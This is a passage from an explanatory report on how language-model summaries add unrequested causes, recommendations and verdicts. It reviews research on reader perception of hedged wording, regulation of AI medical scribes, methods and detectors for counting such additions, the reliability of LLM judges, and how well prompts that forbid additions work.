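In a follow-up, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each summarised 100 articles under four prompts. When the prompt asked for plain language or real-world significance, every model's summaries had a higher rate of unhedged causal claims than the abstracts. A model trying to be helpful might guess that a reader wants these things, and that guess may also lead to more causal claims. A prompt asking for caution reduced the average rate to 5.0%, though GPT-4.1 did not improve. Penn's Computational Social Science Lab also reports that models can change their summaries to suit a user's attitudes and beliefs, so an addition meant to serve a particular reader might only repeat what that reader already thinks.

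Softer wording only partly keeps readers from inferring a cause. *How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) describes experiments in which Adams and colleagues at Cardiff University asked 71 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly headlines implied a cause. Direct statements, such as "Being breastfed makes children behave better", scored 75 or more. Headlines with "is linked to" and "is associated with" both scored about 50, although style guides treat the second phrase as purely correlational. Science education made no difference to the ratings.

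In further experiments, readers treated "may", "might" and "could" as interchangeable and rated them as no more causal than a correlational statement, but they rated "can" as much stronger. By this measure, "the rise may reflect pollen" is an improvement on "pollen drove the rise". Replacing "may reflect" with "is associated with" would not improve it further, because readers would still infer a moderate causal link from either wording.

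The ratings also affect how researchers should count exaggeration. The Cardiff group originally found exaggeration in a third of the press releases in its 2014 data. When it recounted the press releases and news, including only changes that readers would notice, the share was about one-fifth. A count of causal additions in model summaries could be inflated in the same way if researchers treated "linked to" as stronger than "associated with".

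### When a verdict changes a decision

An overall judgement may influence readers more than a causal claim, especially if they have little other information. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often models changed the sentiment of reviews and interviews when summarising them, using an LLM to label the sentiment before and after. The rate was about 22% in the version they submitted for review and about 26% across six models in a later ScienceBlog article, *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and small versions of Llama and Phi-3, all now old.

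The researchers then tested the effect on 70 people choosing between household products such as kettles and video doorbells. Those who read a summary said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original review. The summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

The researchers chose summaries that had become more positive, so the gap of 32 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of a typical summary. The purchases were hypothetical, and the area chair who assessed the paper for publication called this part a pilot study. One peer reviewer objected that many reviews mix praise and complaints, while the sentiment measure assigns each text to a single category.

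The models changed the overall impression partly by leaving things out. In one case, a customer started by praising a tablet and ended by returning it because of storage, connection and battery problems. The model replaced the customer's verdict with a milder one, presenting the faults as minor drawbacks to set against the tablet's strengths. A rule against adding verdicts wouldn't catch every such change, since a summary can shift a reader's judgement by which facts it includes.

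The experiment still shows that a changed verdict can affect a choice. Shoppers who read only a summary have no other knowledge of the product to check it against. A ward manager who reads that the department is "under strain" can compare that with experience, but a regional official usually can't, and might move money or staff because of it.

### Recording care and recommending it

OpenAI has a separate rule for medical, legal and financial advice. The model should provide information, but not definitive advice that a licensed professional is better placed to give. When a user reports dizziness on standing up, it may list possible causes and explain when to see a doctor, but it should not simply reply, "You have orthostatic hypotension." The model should also include a short disclaimer or suggest seeking qualified help, so the rule sometimes requires a recommendation that the user did not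 request.

Medical-device law, by contrast, is meant to decide which products regulators should oversee. In England, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. In April 2025, NHS England applied these regulations to ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Under its guidance, a product that only transcribed speech, in a form that clinicians could easily check, was probably not a medical device. A product that used generative AI to summarise the consultation probably was, even if it recommended nothing, and needed at least Class I status, the lowest risk class.

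US law focuses more on what the software does with the record. Under section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, software that stores or displays patient records can fall outside the definition of a device. It loses that exemption if its maker intends it to interpret or analyse the records for diagnosis or treatment. Software that gives recommendations to health professionals can also be exempt, but only if those professionals can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software, and if it doesn't analyse medical images or certain diagnostic signals. This exemption doesn't cover recommendations made directly to patients.

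Suppose a patient tells the doctor about wheezing at night, and the doctor doesn't change the treatment. A note that records the wheezing documents the visit. If the model adds "Start a daily preventer inhaler", the note contains a recommendation the doctor never made, and a colleague could mistake it for the doctor's decision. The legal tests in both countries depend largely on what a manufacturer intends its product to be used for. A scribe sold only for taking notes can still produce such a sentence by accident, so its legal classification doesn't guarantee that its notes contain only what happened in the consultation.

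## How additions are detected and counted

Anyone with a recording of the consultation can tell that the doctor never said "Start a daily preventer inhaler". Counting such additions across thousands of summaries is harder because two people can disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins, what kind of statement each one is, and whether the source supports it. A count needs rules for all three. No known study has applied a full set of rules to unrequested causes, recommendations and verdicts, but researchers have built and tested tools for most of the steps.

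### From a summary to a rate

1. List the kinds of statement that the instruction asks for. Do this before reading any output, so that the outputs can't influence the list.
2. Split the summary into claims that each state one thing.
3. Label each claim as a description, causal claim, recommendation or verdict.
4. Check whether the source supports the claim.
5. Check whether the claim's kind is on the list from step 1.
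6. Count the claim as an unrequested addition if it fails both checks. Then report the share of claims that are additions and the share of summaries that contain at least one.

Because the instruction is "Describe the trend in two sentences", only descriptions go on the list. The model's answer about the asthma visits is then split into six claims.

| Claim | Kind | In the source? | Requested? | Addition? |
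|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits rose from 118 in February to 171 in May | Description | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rise was 45% | Description | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visits fell to 149 in June | Description | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pollen probably caused the rise | Causal claim | No | No | Yes |
| Clinics should stock more inhalers | Recommendation | No | No | Yes |
| The service is under strain | Verdict | No | No | Yes |

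Half of the claims are additions. Someone who counted the 45% and the two figures behind it as one claim would get three out of five, or 60%. Rates per claim can therefore be compared only between studies that split summaries in the same way. The rate per summary avoids this problem, but a summary with one hedged cause counts the same as one with ten recommendations.

The same per-claim rate can also correspond to different per-summary rates, depending on how the additions are distributed. Suppose 200 summaries contain six claims each, and 60 of the 1,200 claims (5%) are additions. If no summary has more than one addition, 30% of the summaries are affected. If each affected summary has three, as in the asthma example, 10% are affected. If the additions fall at random, the share is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

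Steps 4 and 5 have to stay separate because a support check alone would pass a cause that the source supports but the user didn't request, such as the ward manager's explanation about the neighbouring clinic. Such claims aren't additions, but they should be counted separately because a user who had prohibited causes would consider them failures.

### Labelling causes and advice

The simplest way to find causal claims is to search for words such as "because" and "led to". This misses "Visits rose as the pollen season took hold", where the only causal word is an ordinary "as". Zadrozny (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models*, gives an example of a causal claim with no causal verb, a sentence stating that a man would be free from diabetes if he had eaten less sugar. Recommendations can also imply causes, since there is little reason to advise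 an action that has no effect. Haber and colleagues (2022), in *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, therefore looked at action recommendations as well as linking phrases when estimating how strongly articles in 18 health journals implied causality.

A word list also flags sentences that state no cause. Lists of causal verbs usually include "increase" and "reduce", so they flag "Visits increased in May", and a description of a trend consists largely of sentences like that.

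In *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings*, Yu, Li and Wang (2019) trained classifiers on whole sentences instead. They labelled 3,061 sentences from the conclusions of medical abstracts as correlational, conditional causal, direct causal or none of these. Two annotators agreed almost perfectly on a sample from 30 abstracts (kappa 0.98), and one labelled the rest. The best classifier used BioBERT, a small language model with extra training on biomedical text. The group later used the same sentences to build the classifier in *Causal Language in Observational Studies*.

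Two measures matter most for a count: *recall*, the share of real cases that a detector flags, and *specificity*, the share of other cases that it leaves alone. If the two causal labels are merged, the errors that Yu and colleagues published give a recall of 89% and a specificity of 96%. Some false alarms came from sentences with causal wording but no finding, such as a remark that nurses' training "is critical to achieving positive results". The classifier also made errors on causes expressed as nouns, as in "the key role of" exercise.

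A classifier trained on Yu and colleagues' sentences would probably do worse on trend summaries. The researchers defined causation narrowly, as one measured variable affecting another, and noted that writers rarely use "because" for such relations. "May was high because a neighbouring clinic closed" explains one event by another, so it has little in common with the training sentences.

Li, Wang and Yu (2021), in *Detecting Health Advice in Medical Research Literature*, built a similar tool for recommendations. Their label "strong advice" covers outright recommendations, such as "clinics should stock more inhalers". "Weak advice" covers hints, such as a statement that a test "may be suitable" for diagnosis. The classifier reached an average F1 of 0.93 out of 1 on 5,982 sentences from the conclusions of abstracts. *F1* combines recall with *precision*, the share of flags that are correct.

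The labels don't quite match the definition of a recommendation used here. Li and colleagues count suggestions for future studies as "no advice" because they don't concern health practice, but a model that ends a description with "further research is needed" has still proposed a follow-up action that nobody requested. The two classifiers and Peters and Chin-Yee's coding scheme also have no label for verdicts, so none of the three would detect an addition such as "the service is under strain".

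Researchers can also put such labels into a prompt for a language model. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Public Health Classification and Extraction Tasks* (2024) includes a prompt with Yu and colleagues' four definitions and seven labelled examples. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification* (2023), some prompts number strong advice 2 and weak advice 1, while others do the reverse, so a program that read only the digit would mix up the two.

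Zadrozny lists five tests that annotators can use for borderline sentences. A sentence is not causal if the reader can't form a "why" question about the effect, if the supposed cause doesn't come before the effect, if the effect is equally likely without it, or if cause and effect can readily swap places. It is probably causal if "X causes Y" or "Due to X, Y" would be a fair rewording. "Visits rose as the pollen season took hold" passes this last test.

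Even with these tests, people agreed only about 30% to 50% of the time. In Zadrozny's own experiment, newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed on 88% to 91% of causal relationships between events. This consistency is useful, but models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

### Checking a claim against its source

Two older kinds of tool automate the support check. An *entailment* check estimates the probability that the source implies the claim. A *question-answering* check turns the summary into questions and looks for the answers in the source. For the pollen sentence, one question might be "What probably caused the rise?" The table of visits doesn't contain the answer, so the claim fails.

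Different automatic checks can give very different results for the same summaries. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 summaries averaged 34 out of 100 on SummaC and 72 on AlignScore across eight datasets. That gap could reflect different scales, but the two checks also ranked the summaries differently. Summaries of books had the highest AlignScore of the eight sets (98) and one of the three lowest SummaC scores (27). Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step raised the SummaC score for summaries of scientific papers from 25 to 41 but cut their AlignScore from 56 to 7.

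When an LLM judge looks for additions, the result depends on which inferences its prompt allows. The strict prompt in *Averaging Bias* tells the judge to reject any inference that the source does not support. The prompt in *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a study of dialogue summaries, lets the judge accept inference that "follows naturally from the transcript". In the earlier example, a ward manager, "alarmed by the May figures", asks for two more nurses. A judge would have to reject the alarm under the first prompt but could accept it under the second.

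Recommendations need a different question because the *Averaging Bias* prompt covers only factual content. A judge using it might accept "Clinics should stock more inhalers" because the sentence contains no fact to reject. Asking the judge whether the source makes the same recommendation avoids this.

When the source and the summary both link the same two things, the check has to compare how strongly each states the link. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes two methods. One labels the strength of each sentence separately and compares the labels, while the other uses a model that takes both sentences and predicts whether one exaggerates the other. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021) reports that the hardest pairs for such models included those in which one text hedged a cause and the other stated it directly, while exaggerations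 of purely correlational findings were easier. Such models are thus more likely to miss a change from "may lower" to "lowers" than a change from "was associated with" to "lowers".

### Circumstantial inference in dialogue summaries

The most detailed test of detectors on plausible additions used summaries of everyday conversations. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ramprasad, Ferracane and Lipton, 2024) studied GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a small open model, both now long out of date. Some of the dialogues were chats that linguists had written for research, and others were real spoken conversations. The models were asked only to summarize them.

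Two professional fact-checkers marked the shortest stretches of each summary that misrepresented the dialogue or added information without evidence. The researchers told them not to mark common knowledge or logical inferences. Their agreement was 66.94% by pairwise F1, which treats one person's marks as the correct answers and scores the other's against them, so roughly a third of the marks had no counterpart. This uncertainty carries over to any detector trained on such marks or compared with them.

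About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency, as did over 30% of the two models' summaries combined. An earlier study had found inconsistencies in fewer than 5% of GPT-3's news summaries.

Ramprasad and colleagues then sorted the errors and introduced a category called *circumstantial inference*, for details that the conversation hints at but never states. In one dialogue, Greg and Betsy argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 called Johnny "their son". In another, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey", and the summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter. The first guess is probably right, but the second is weaker because people also call their partners "honey".

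About 38% of the errors in the two models' summaries were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% for BART, an older and smaller model trained specifically to summarise. The larger share can't be explained just by other errors becoming rarer, because nearly all of them would have had to disappear, and they did not. However, one author sorted the errors alone, so it is unknown whether a second person would have put the same ones in this category.

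The examples concern family ties, but a model also infers unstated information from hints when it names pollen as the cause of a spring rise in asthma. Ramprasad and colleagues consider some of these inferences reasonable in casual conversation, where speakers leave out what they both know. They consider it more serious for a model to infer from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes.

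The researchers then tested whether automatic detectors could tell which summaries contained errors. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of recall and specificity, where guessing scores 50%. The prompts in the last three rows included four worked examples.

| Detector | Older summarisation models | GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval (question answering) | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| QAFactEval (question answering) | 45.0% | 39.8% |
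| SummaC-ZS (entailment) | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| SummaC-Conv (entailment) | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT, single yes-or-no question | 72.1% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT-Span | 72.2% | 64.8% |
| ChatGPT-MoE | 75.6% | 70.3% |

The first four tools did no better than guessing. QAFactEval did worse, and reversing all its decisions on the newer summaries would have given 60.2%. Each of these tools produces a score that needs a cut-off, which was chosen using about 150 summaries. Poorly chosen cut-offs may explain part of the failure, so the table could understate what the tools can do.

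The last two rows are the researchers' own methods. In ChatGPT-Span, a model first lists the unsupported parts of a summary, then rates how well the dialogue supports each part from 1 to 5. The method keeps only the parts rated below 5. ChatGPT-MoE runs the first step once for each type of error, with a definition of that type in the prompt. This helped most noticeably with circumstantial inference.

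Finding the exact words was much harder. ChatGPT-MoE found 31% of the text that the annotators had marked, and 36% of what it flagged was correct, for an F1 of 33%. That is about half the agreement between the two annotators, though far above QAFactEval's 9%. This score may be slightly too high, because the definitions in the prompts came from errors in the same collection of summaries. The design would still be easy to adapt to unrequested additions, with one prompt each for causes, recommendations and verdicts.

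No one appears to have repeated this test on current models. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) cites the study as evidence that plausible but unsupported content is hard to detect automatically. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) covers newer models and finds that those trained to reason before answering wrote more complete and concise summaries, but not more faithful ones. GPT-5 scored 96.4% for faithfulness, which was not a meaningful improvement over GPT-4o. The score covers faithfulness as a whole, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors were plausible inferences. Newer models have also since replaced GPT-5.

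### Whether judges notice a stronger claim

LLM judges now do much of this work, and researchers usually test them by checking that irrelevant changes, such as a different format, don't affect their verdicts. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a judge's verdict changes when a claim is made broader or stronger. For example, the claim "The inhaler may reduce attacks in adults with mild asthma" becomes broader if "adults with mild asthma" is changed to "all adults with asthma", and stronger if "may" is deleted.

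A language model generated the edits, and three annotators judged what they meant by labelling 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the edited version. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs. Seven models then judged the pairs that passed this check. Their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim go further.

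| Edit | Share of edits that changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Removal of a condition | 37.9% |
| One observation restated as a general fact | 35.8% |
| Wider population | 29.9% |
| Added intensifier | 23.5% |
| Removal of a hedge | 21.0% |

All seven judges detected wider scope more often than greater strength. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout the least, at 9.3%. Haiku was also the least consistent when it regraded the same material. These are mostly small or inexpensive models, so the strongest judges of late 2026 may do better. But many studies use cheap judges because they need thousands of verdicts, and these judges would often miss a change from "may reduce" to "reduces".

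In their abstract, Chen and colleagues also offer the difference between scope and strength as an explanation for why Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt led to broader conclusions. They say they have not tested this explanation, so it is still a hypothesis.

Their other experiments show that a judge can pass a test for the wrong reason. A simple program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, reproduced 67.4% of people's choices between chatbot answers in MT-Bench, a popular test set. A test set for additions could have the same flaw if every summary with an added cause were longer than its plain counterpart. Replacing a sentence in the plain summary, instead of adding one, would prevent that.

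### Different judges and different totals

The choice of judge can change a count even when the instructions stay the same. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score the same 1,946 transcripts of calls between company managers and financial analysts on 13 measures. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings. For sentiment it was 0.85.

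The lowest correlation, 0.23, was on the measure with the most explicit rule, which was to count names, dates, amounts and similar details and divide by the number of words. The models may have counted poorly because the managers' answers were long, averaging 3,900 words per call. To avoid that problem when counting additions, a model can label one claim at a time and ordinary software can do the arithmetic. The models agreed no more often when both reported high confidence. Newer and stronger models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained.

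A complete evaluation also has to count what a summary leaves out. In *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, Grieser, Cookson and colleagues distinguish between *omission*, where a summary loses content from the source, and *injection*, where it adds content. LeCompte reports in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* that the team used GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 mini, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old, to summarise risk sections of annual reports and transcripts of earnings calls from large US companies. The documents dated from 2005 to 2024.

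Both rates need to be measured because a model can avoid additions by writing almost nothing. The summary "Visits changed" adds nothing to the asthma table, but it leaves out everything the user wanted. An injection rate is still too broad to measure unrequested additions, because a wrong date and an invented cause would both raise it. Labelling each injected claim by type would separate these errors.

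### Rare additions and false alarms

A detector that looks accurate can still be wrong about most of what it flags. If 60 of 1,200 claims are additions, a detector with 80% recall and 95% specificity finds 48 of them, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,140 claims, or 57.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Other claims | 57 | 1,083 | 1,140 |
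| Total | 105 | 1,095 | 1,200 |

The detector flags 105 claims as additions, and 48 of those flags (46%) are correct. It labels 94% of all claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would label 95% correctly, because only 5% of the claims are additions. If half of the claims were additions, 94% of the detector's flags would be correct. A test set with equal numbers of additions and other claims therefore makes a detector look much more precise than it will be on ordinary summaries.

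Li and colleagues trained an advice classifier on a set of sentences, about 40% of which contained advice. When they applied it to whole abstracts, where fewer than 5% of sentences did, its recall stayed above 90%, but its precision fell from 0.91 to 0.52 for weak advice and from 0.92 to 0.63 for strong advice. Ignoring the first half of each abstract, where advice is rare, raised precision to 0.77 and 0.94. In the discussion sections of papers, this would have missed the 29% of advice that came in the first half. For those sections, they retrained the classifier on discussion sentences and gave it extra information, such as whether a sentence was in the past tense.

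If recall and specificity are known, the total can be corrected:

estimated share of additions = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

In the example, 105 of 1,200 claims is 8.75%, so the estimated rate is (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05. That is 60 of the 1,200 claims, which matches the true number of additions. *Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* presents methods for such corrections and demonstrates them on simulated data and on real classifications by language models.

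The correction is only as accurate as the measured error rates. If researchers estimate the 95% specificity from 200 human-checked claims, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The same 105 flags would imply about 12 additions if the true specificity were 92%, and about 104 if it were 98%. Checking 2,000 claims narrows the range to between 45 and 75 additions. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economic research, describes collecting validation data as the only way to deal with this kind of error.

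A corrected total doesn't identify which flags are wrong. People can read all 105 flagged claims and discard the false alarms, but the 12 missed additions are among 1,095 claims that nobody has read. A random sample of 100 of those claims would miss all 12 additions about a third of the time, and a sample of 300 would miss them all about 2% of the time.

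## Instructions that limit or forbid additions

The most direct way to keep causes and advice out of a summary is to mention them in the instruction. Each of these four constraints could follow "Describe the trend in two sentences" in the asthma example.

| Constraint | Wording |
|---|---|
| Request for accuracy | "Be accurate and do not introduce any errors." |
| Prohibition | "Do not suggest causes." |
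| Positive limit | "State only the direction, size and dates of change." |
| Worked example | A table of visits to a fracture clinic, followed by "Visits rose from 80 in January to 96 in March, then fell to 88 in April." |

A request for accuracy rules out errors but doesn't forbid any particular kind of statement, such as a cause. Pollen is a plausible cause of a spring rise in asthma, so a model may not treat the pollen sentence as an error. Such general requests have had mixed results. Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt made most models' conclusions broader, while the Penn group's request for caution reduced causal claims in most models.

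A prompt can prohibit a specific kind of statement, and at least one prompt for clinical notes prohibits added causes. But a prohibition applies only to the kinds of statement it lists. "Clinics should stock more inhalers" and "the service is under strain" both comply with "Do not suggest causes". A longer list would exclude those two but might still allow a prediction, such as "visits will probably keep falling in July". Prohibiting causes also excludes those in the source, such as the ward manager's note about the neighbouring clinic.

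A positive limit, which states what a summary should contain, excludes causes, advice, verdicts and predictions without listing them. The main risk is that a model following it strictly would also leave out things the user forgot to ask for, such as a footnote saying that the June figure covers only three weeks. Models also don't always follow such limits. LLaVA 1.6, for example, added a recommendation about Malawi despite an instruction to focus on the data.

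A worked example conveys tone and level of detail, which are hard to describe in a rule. But the model has to infer which features of the example matter. It might copy the example's one rise and one fall and overlook a second peak in new data. It might also miss that the example omits a cause on purpose, because nothing in the fracture clinic's figures suggests one. A table of winter visits to a clinic in a ski resort would be a better example, because the description would omit an obvious cause.

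ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that Seed2.0 Pro scored 65% on following worked examples and 88% on including specified content in the company's own test of 912 Chinese prompts. This is only a rough comparison of these skills, because the prompts in one category may have been harder, and including something is not the same as leaving it out. Still, the gap is a reason to combine an example with a written rule.

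No published study appears to have compared all four constraints on summaries. The closest evidence comes from simpler tasks, such as avoiding a single banned word.

### One forbidden word

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, 2,500 prompts that each had one expected answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The model had to reply with one word. A second version of each prompt added a ban, such as "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer". Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, 40,000 in total.

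Rana also measured how likely the model was to give the word without the ban, and called this probability *semantic pressure*. The higher it was, the more often the ban failed.

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

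Rana fitted a curve to these results:

P(violation) = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · P₀).

P₀ is the semantic pressure, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The curve rises from about 5% when P₀ is 0 to about 45% when P₀ is 1. It describes averages well, but individual prompts vary widely around it.

The ban worked best on the most likely words, reducing their probability by about 56 percentage points on average in the top band. In the bottom band, it made almost no difference overall. It slightly lowered the word's probability in most of those prompts, but raised it by an average of 41 points in the 62 prompts where the model's most probable answer still contained the word.

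To find out where the ban takes effect, Rana examined the model's 28 successive layers, numbered 0 to 27. The forbidden word's probability is close to zero until layer 22, then rises sharply. Each layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. In the last layers, the feed-forward networks raise the forbidden word's probability, and the attention parts lower it slightly.

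The balance differs between failures and successes. Rana measured it in *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For the most likely words, the final feed-forward network added 12.4 logits to the forbidden word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. Without the ban, the two groups of prompts looked nearly identical.

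Rana then replaced the model's activity at one layer with that layer's activity from a run without the ban. Doing this in the early layers changed nothing. In the late layers, it raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 38 points where the ban had worked, and lowered it by up to 15 points where the ban had failed. The ban therefore takes effect in the late layers, including when it backfires.

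The ban made the word more likely in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In 40% of failures, it lowered the word's probability by more than 10 points, but not enough, and in the remaining 33% it changed little. Most failures in this test thus happened because the ban was too weak, and Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison with a pink elephant would fit only about a quarter of them.

Rana also checked whether the model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". It did in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this cannot explain why a ban fails. The first version of the paper contained errors, and all the figures here come from the corrected version.

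### From a banned word to a banned kind of statement

The link between a model's habits and its failures to follow prohibitions probably holds for summaries too. A model that explains a rise in asthma visits in 80% of its summaries when given no constraint is likely to break the instruction "Do not suggest causes" more often than a model that explains it in 10%. A user who plans to summarise hundreds of tables can first summarise some without the instruction to see how often causes appear. If they rarely do, adding the instruction will make little difference.

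The failure rates don't apply to a ban on causes. Such a ban may be easier to obey, because a description of the asthma table is complete without a cause, whereas banning "Paris" removes the only good one-word answer. It may also be harder, because a cause can appear anywhere in the summary and take forms as different as "because of pollen", "as the pollen season took hold" and "a typical spring pattern", while a single word has few forms and, in this test, one place to appear.

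"Do not suggest causes" may also prime a model differently from Rana's ban. It doesn't contain the word "pollen", so it can't prompt that word directly, although it might make explanations in general more likely. "Do not blame pollen" would be closer to Rana's ban, but it wouldn't rule out other causes, such as a virus. Rana suggests banning a category, such as cities, or stating what the answer may contain, but tested neither.

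For important uses, Rana recommends filtering the output as well. A simple search can find a forbidden word, but finding a forbidden cause takes a classifier or an LLM judge, either of which can make mistakes.

Newer models handle banned words much better, at least when editing. On NC-Bench's online leaderboard *Forbidden words eliminated*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and many other models have perfect scores for rewriting a text without certain words. The models only had to remove words from a text they were given, so the scores don't show how well they would avoid a forbidden kind of statement while writing a summary.

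### Instructions that go against training habits

If training has made explanations a habit, an instruction to leave them out has to override that habit. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on instructions that conflict with trained habits. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, are of eight types and reverse common patterns in the example answers used for instruction tuning, such as correct spelling and tidy lists. LLM judges graded the answers, with 98% accuracy when checked against human experts.

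The table gives the English scores, in percent, of four leading models of 2025.

| Type | What the model has to do | o3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Point out that none of the answer options is right | 57 | 60 | 53 | 30 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Make a set number of typing errors | 88 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| Code without comments | Write code with no explanatory notes | 83 | 84 | 76 | 80 |
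| Counter-conventional formatting | Give several points without lists or paragraphs | 68 | 73 | 57 | 47 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Get a set number of easy questions wrong | 79 | 75 | 86 | 90 |
| Instructional induction | Notice that a familiar-looking problem asks something else | 71 | 65 | 62 | 62 |
| Mid-turn modification | Follow only the last of several changing instructions | 85 | 78 | 80 | 61 |
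| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a text that contains false statements | 82 | 77 | 77 | 85 |
| Overall | | 76 | 74 | 71 | 67 |

Writing code without comments is the closest match to writing a summary without causes, because the instruction forbids a helpful extra that training encourages. All 22 models scored between 62% and 86% on this task in English, including Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which scored 76% despite coming last overall with 30%. Leaving out an extra therefore seems easier than most of the other reversals, and a model's overall score poorly predicts how well it will do this. The prompts often included other rules, such as how to name variables, so some failures may be unrelated to comments.

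Counterfactual answering requires a model to keep its background knowledge out of the answer, as does summarising the asthma table faithfully. In one question, a passage wrongly names H.G. Wells as the writer of *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the model has to answer from the passage without correcting it.

A model can follow the wording of a prohibition and still produce what the user wanted to avoid. In one of the formatting failures, the prompt asked for descriptions of at least 23 high-protein foods and strictly ruled out bullet points, and GPT-OSS-120B replied with a numbered list. The judge counted this as a failure because the user evidently wanted no list at all, although the prompt mentioned only bullets. Similarly, a model told not to suggest causes could offer a recommendation that implies one.

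Models that reason before answering usually did better. The large Qwen3 model scored 54% in English with reasoning and 40% without it, and 71% against 43% in Chinese. On code without comments, however, it scored higher in English without reasoning, at 85% against 80%. When the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of five models scored close to 90% or higher, so they could usually follow the instruction but did not do so reliably.

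ByteDance Seed, which helped create the benchmark, published the newest results. GPT-5.2 scored 72.3%, Claude Opus 4.5 72.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 79.6%, Gemini 3 Flash 80.9% and ByteDance's own Seed2.0 Pro 78.9%. The Gemini models had clearly improved since 2025, while GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5. The company doesn't break these scores down by type. No results appear to be public for the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models, which have since replaced most of the models tested.

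### Small models that return to the usual task

Small models are cheap to run, so many organisations use them for routine summaries. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested whether such models can depart from a familiar task. They used five versions of Qwen3.5, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters (the internal values that training adjusts). The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to a sum.

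A model that can't do a sum might give a different answer by mistake and appear to follow the new instruction. The researchers therefore counted only the questions that a model answered correctly under the normal instruction. The failure rate is the share of these for which it gave the same answer when told to do something else. The table shows results for one of the three datasets for each task, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

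| Model size (billions of parameters) | Wrong option (RACE-Middle) | Opposite sentiment (Rotten Tomatoes) | Twice the answer (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The smallest models mostly ignored the unusual instruction, and the largest mostly followed it. On MultiArith, though, the largest model reverted to the plain answer more than three times as often as the 9-billion-parameter version.

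Wording mattered most for the models of intermediate size. On a set of financial sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57.3% over the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points. For the spread to be that wide, one wording must have failed less than 10% of the time and another more than 80%. All three asked for the opposite sentiment, and one added the prohibition "Do not output that label". The researchers published only the averages and standard deviations, so it is unclear which wording worked best.

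A test of a single wording can therefore be badly misleading. The failure rates are weaker evidence about summaries, because all the models came from one family and the researchers had switched off the models' ability to reason before answering. A deliberately wrong answer also departs further from training than a description without a cause.

### Seven prompts for scientific summaries

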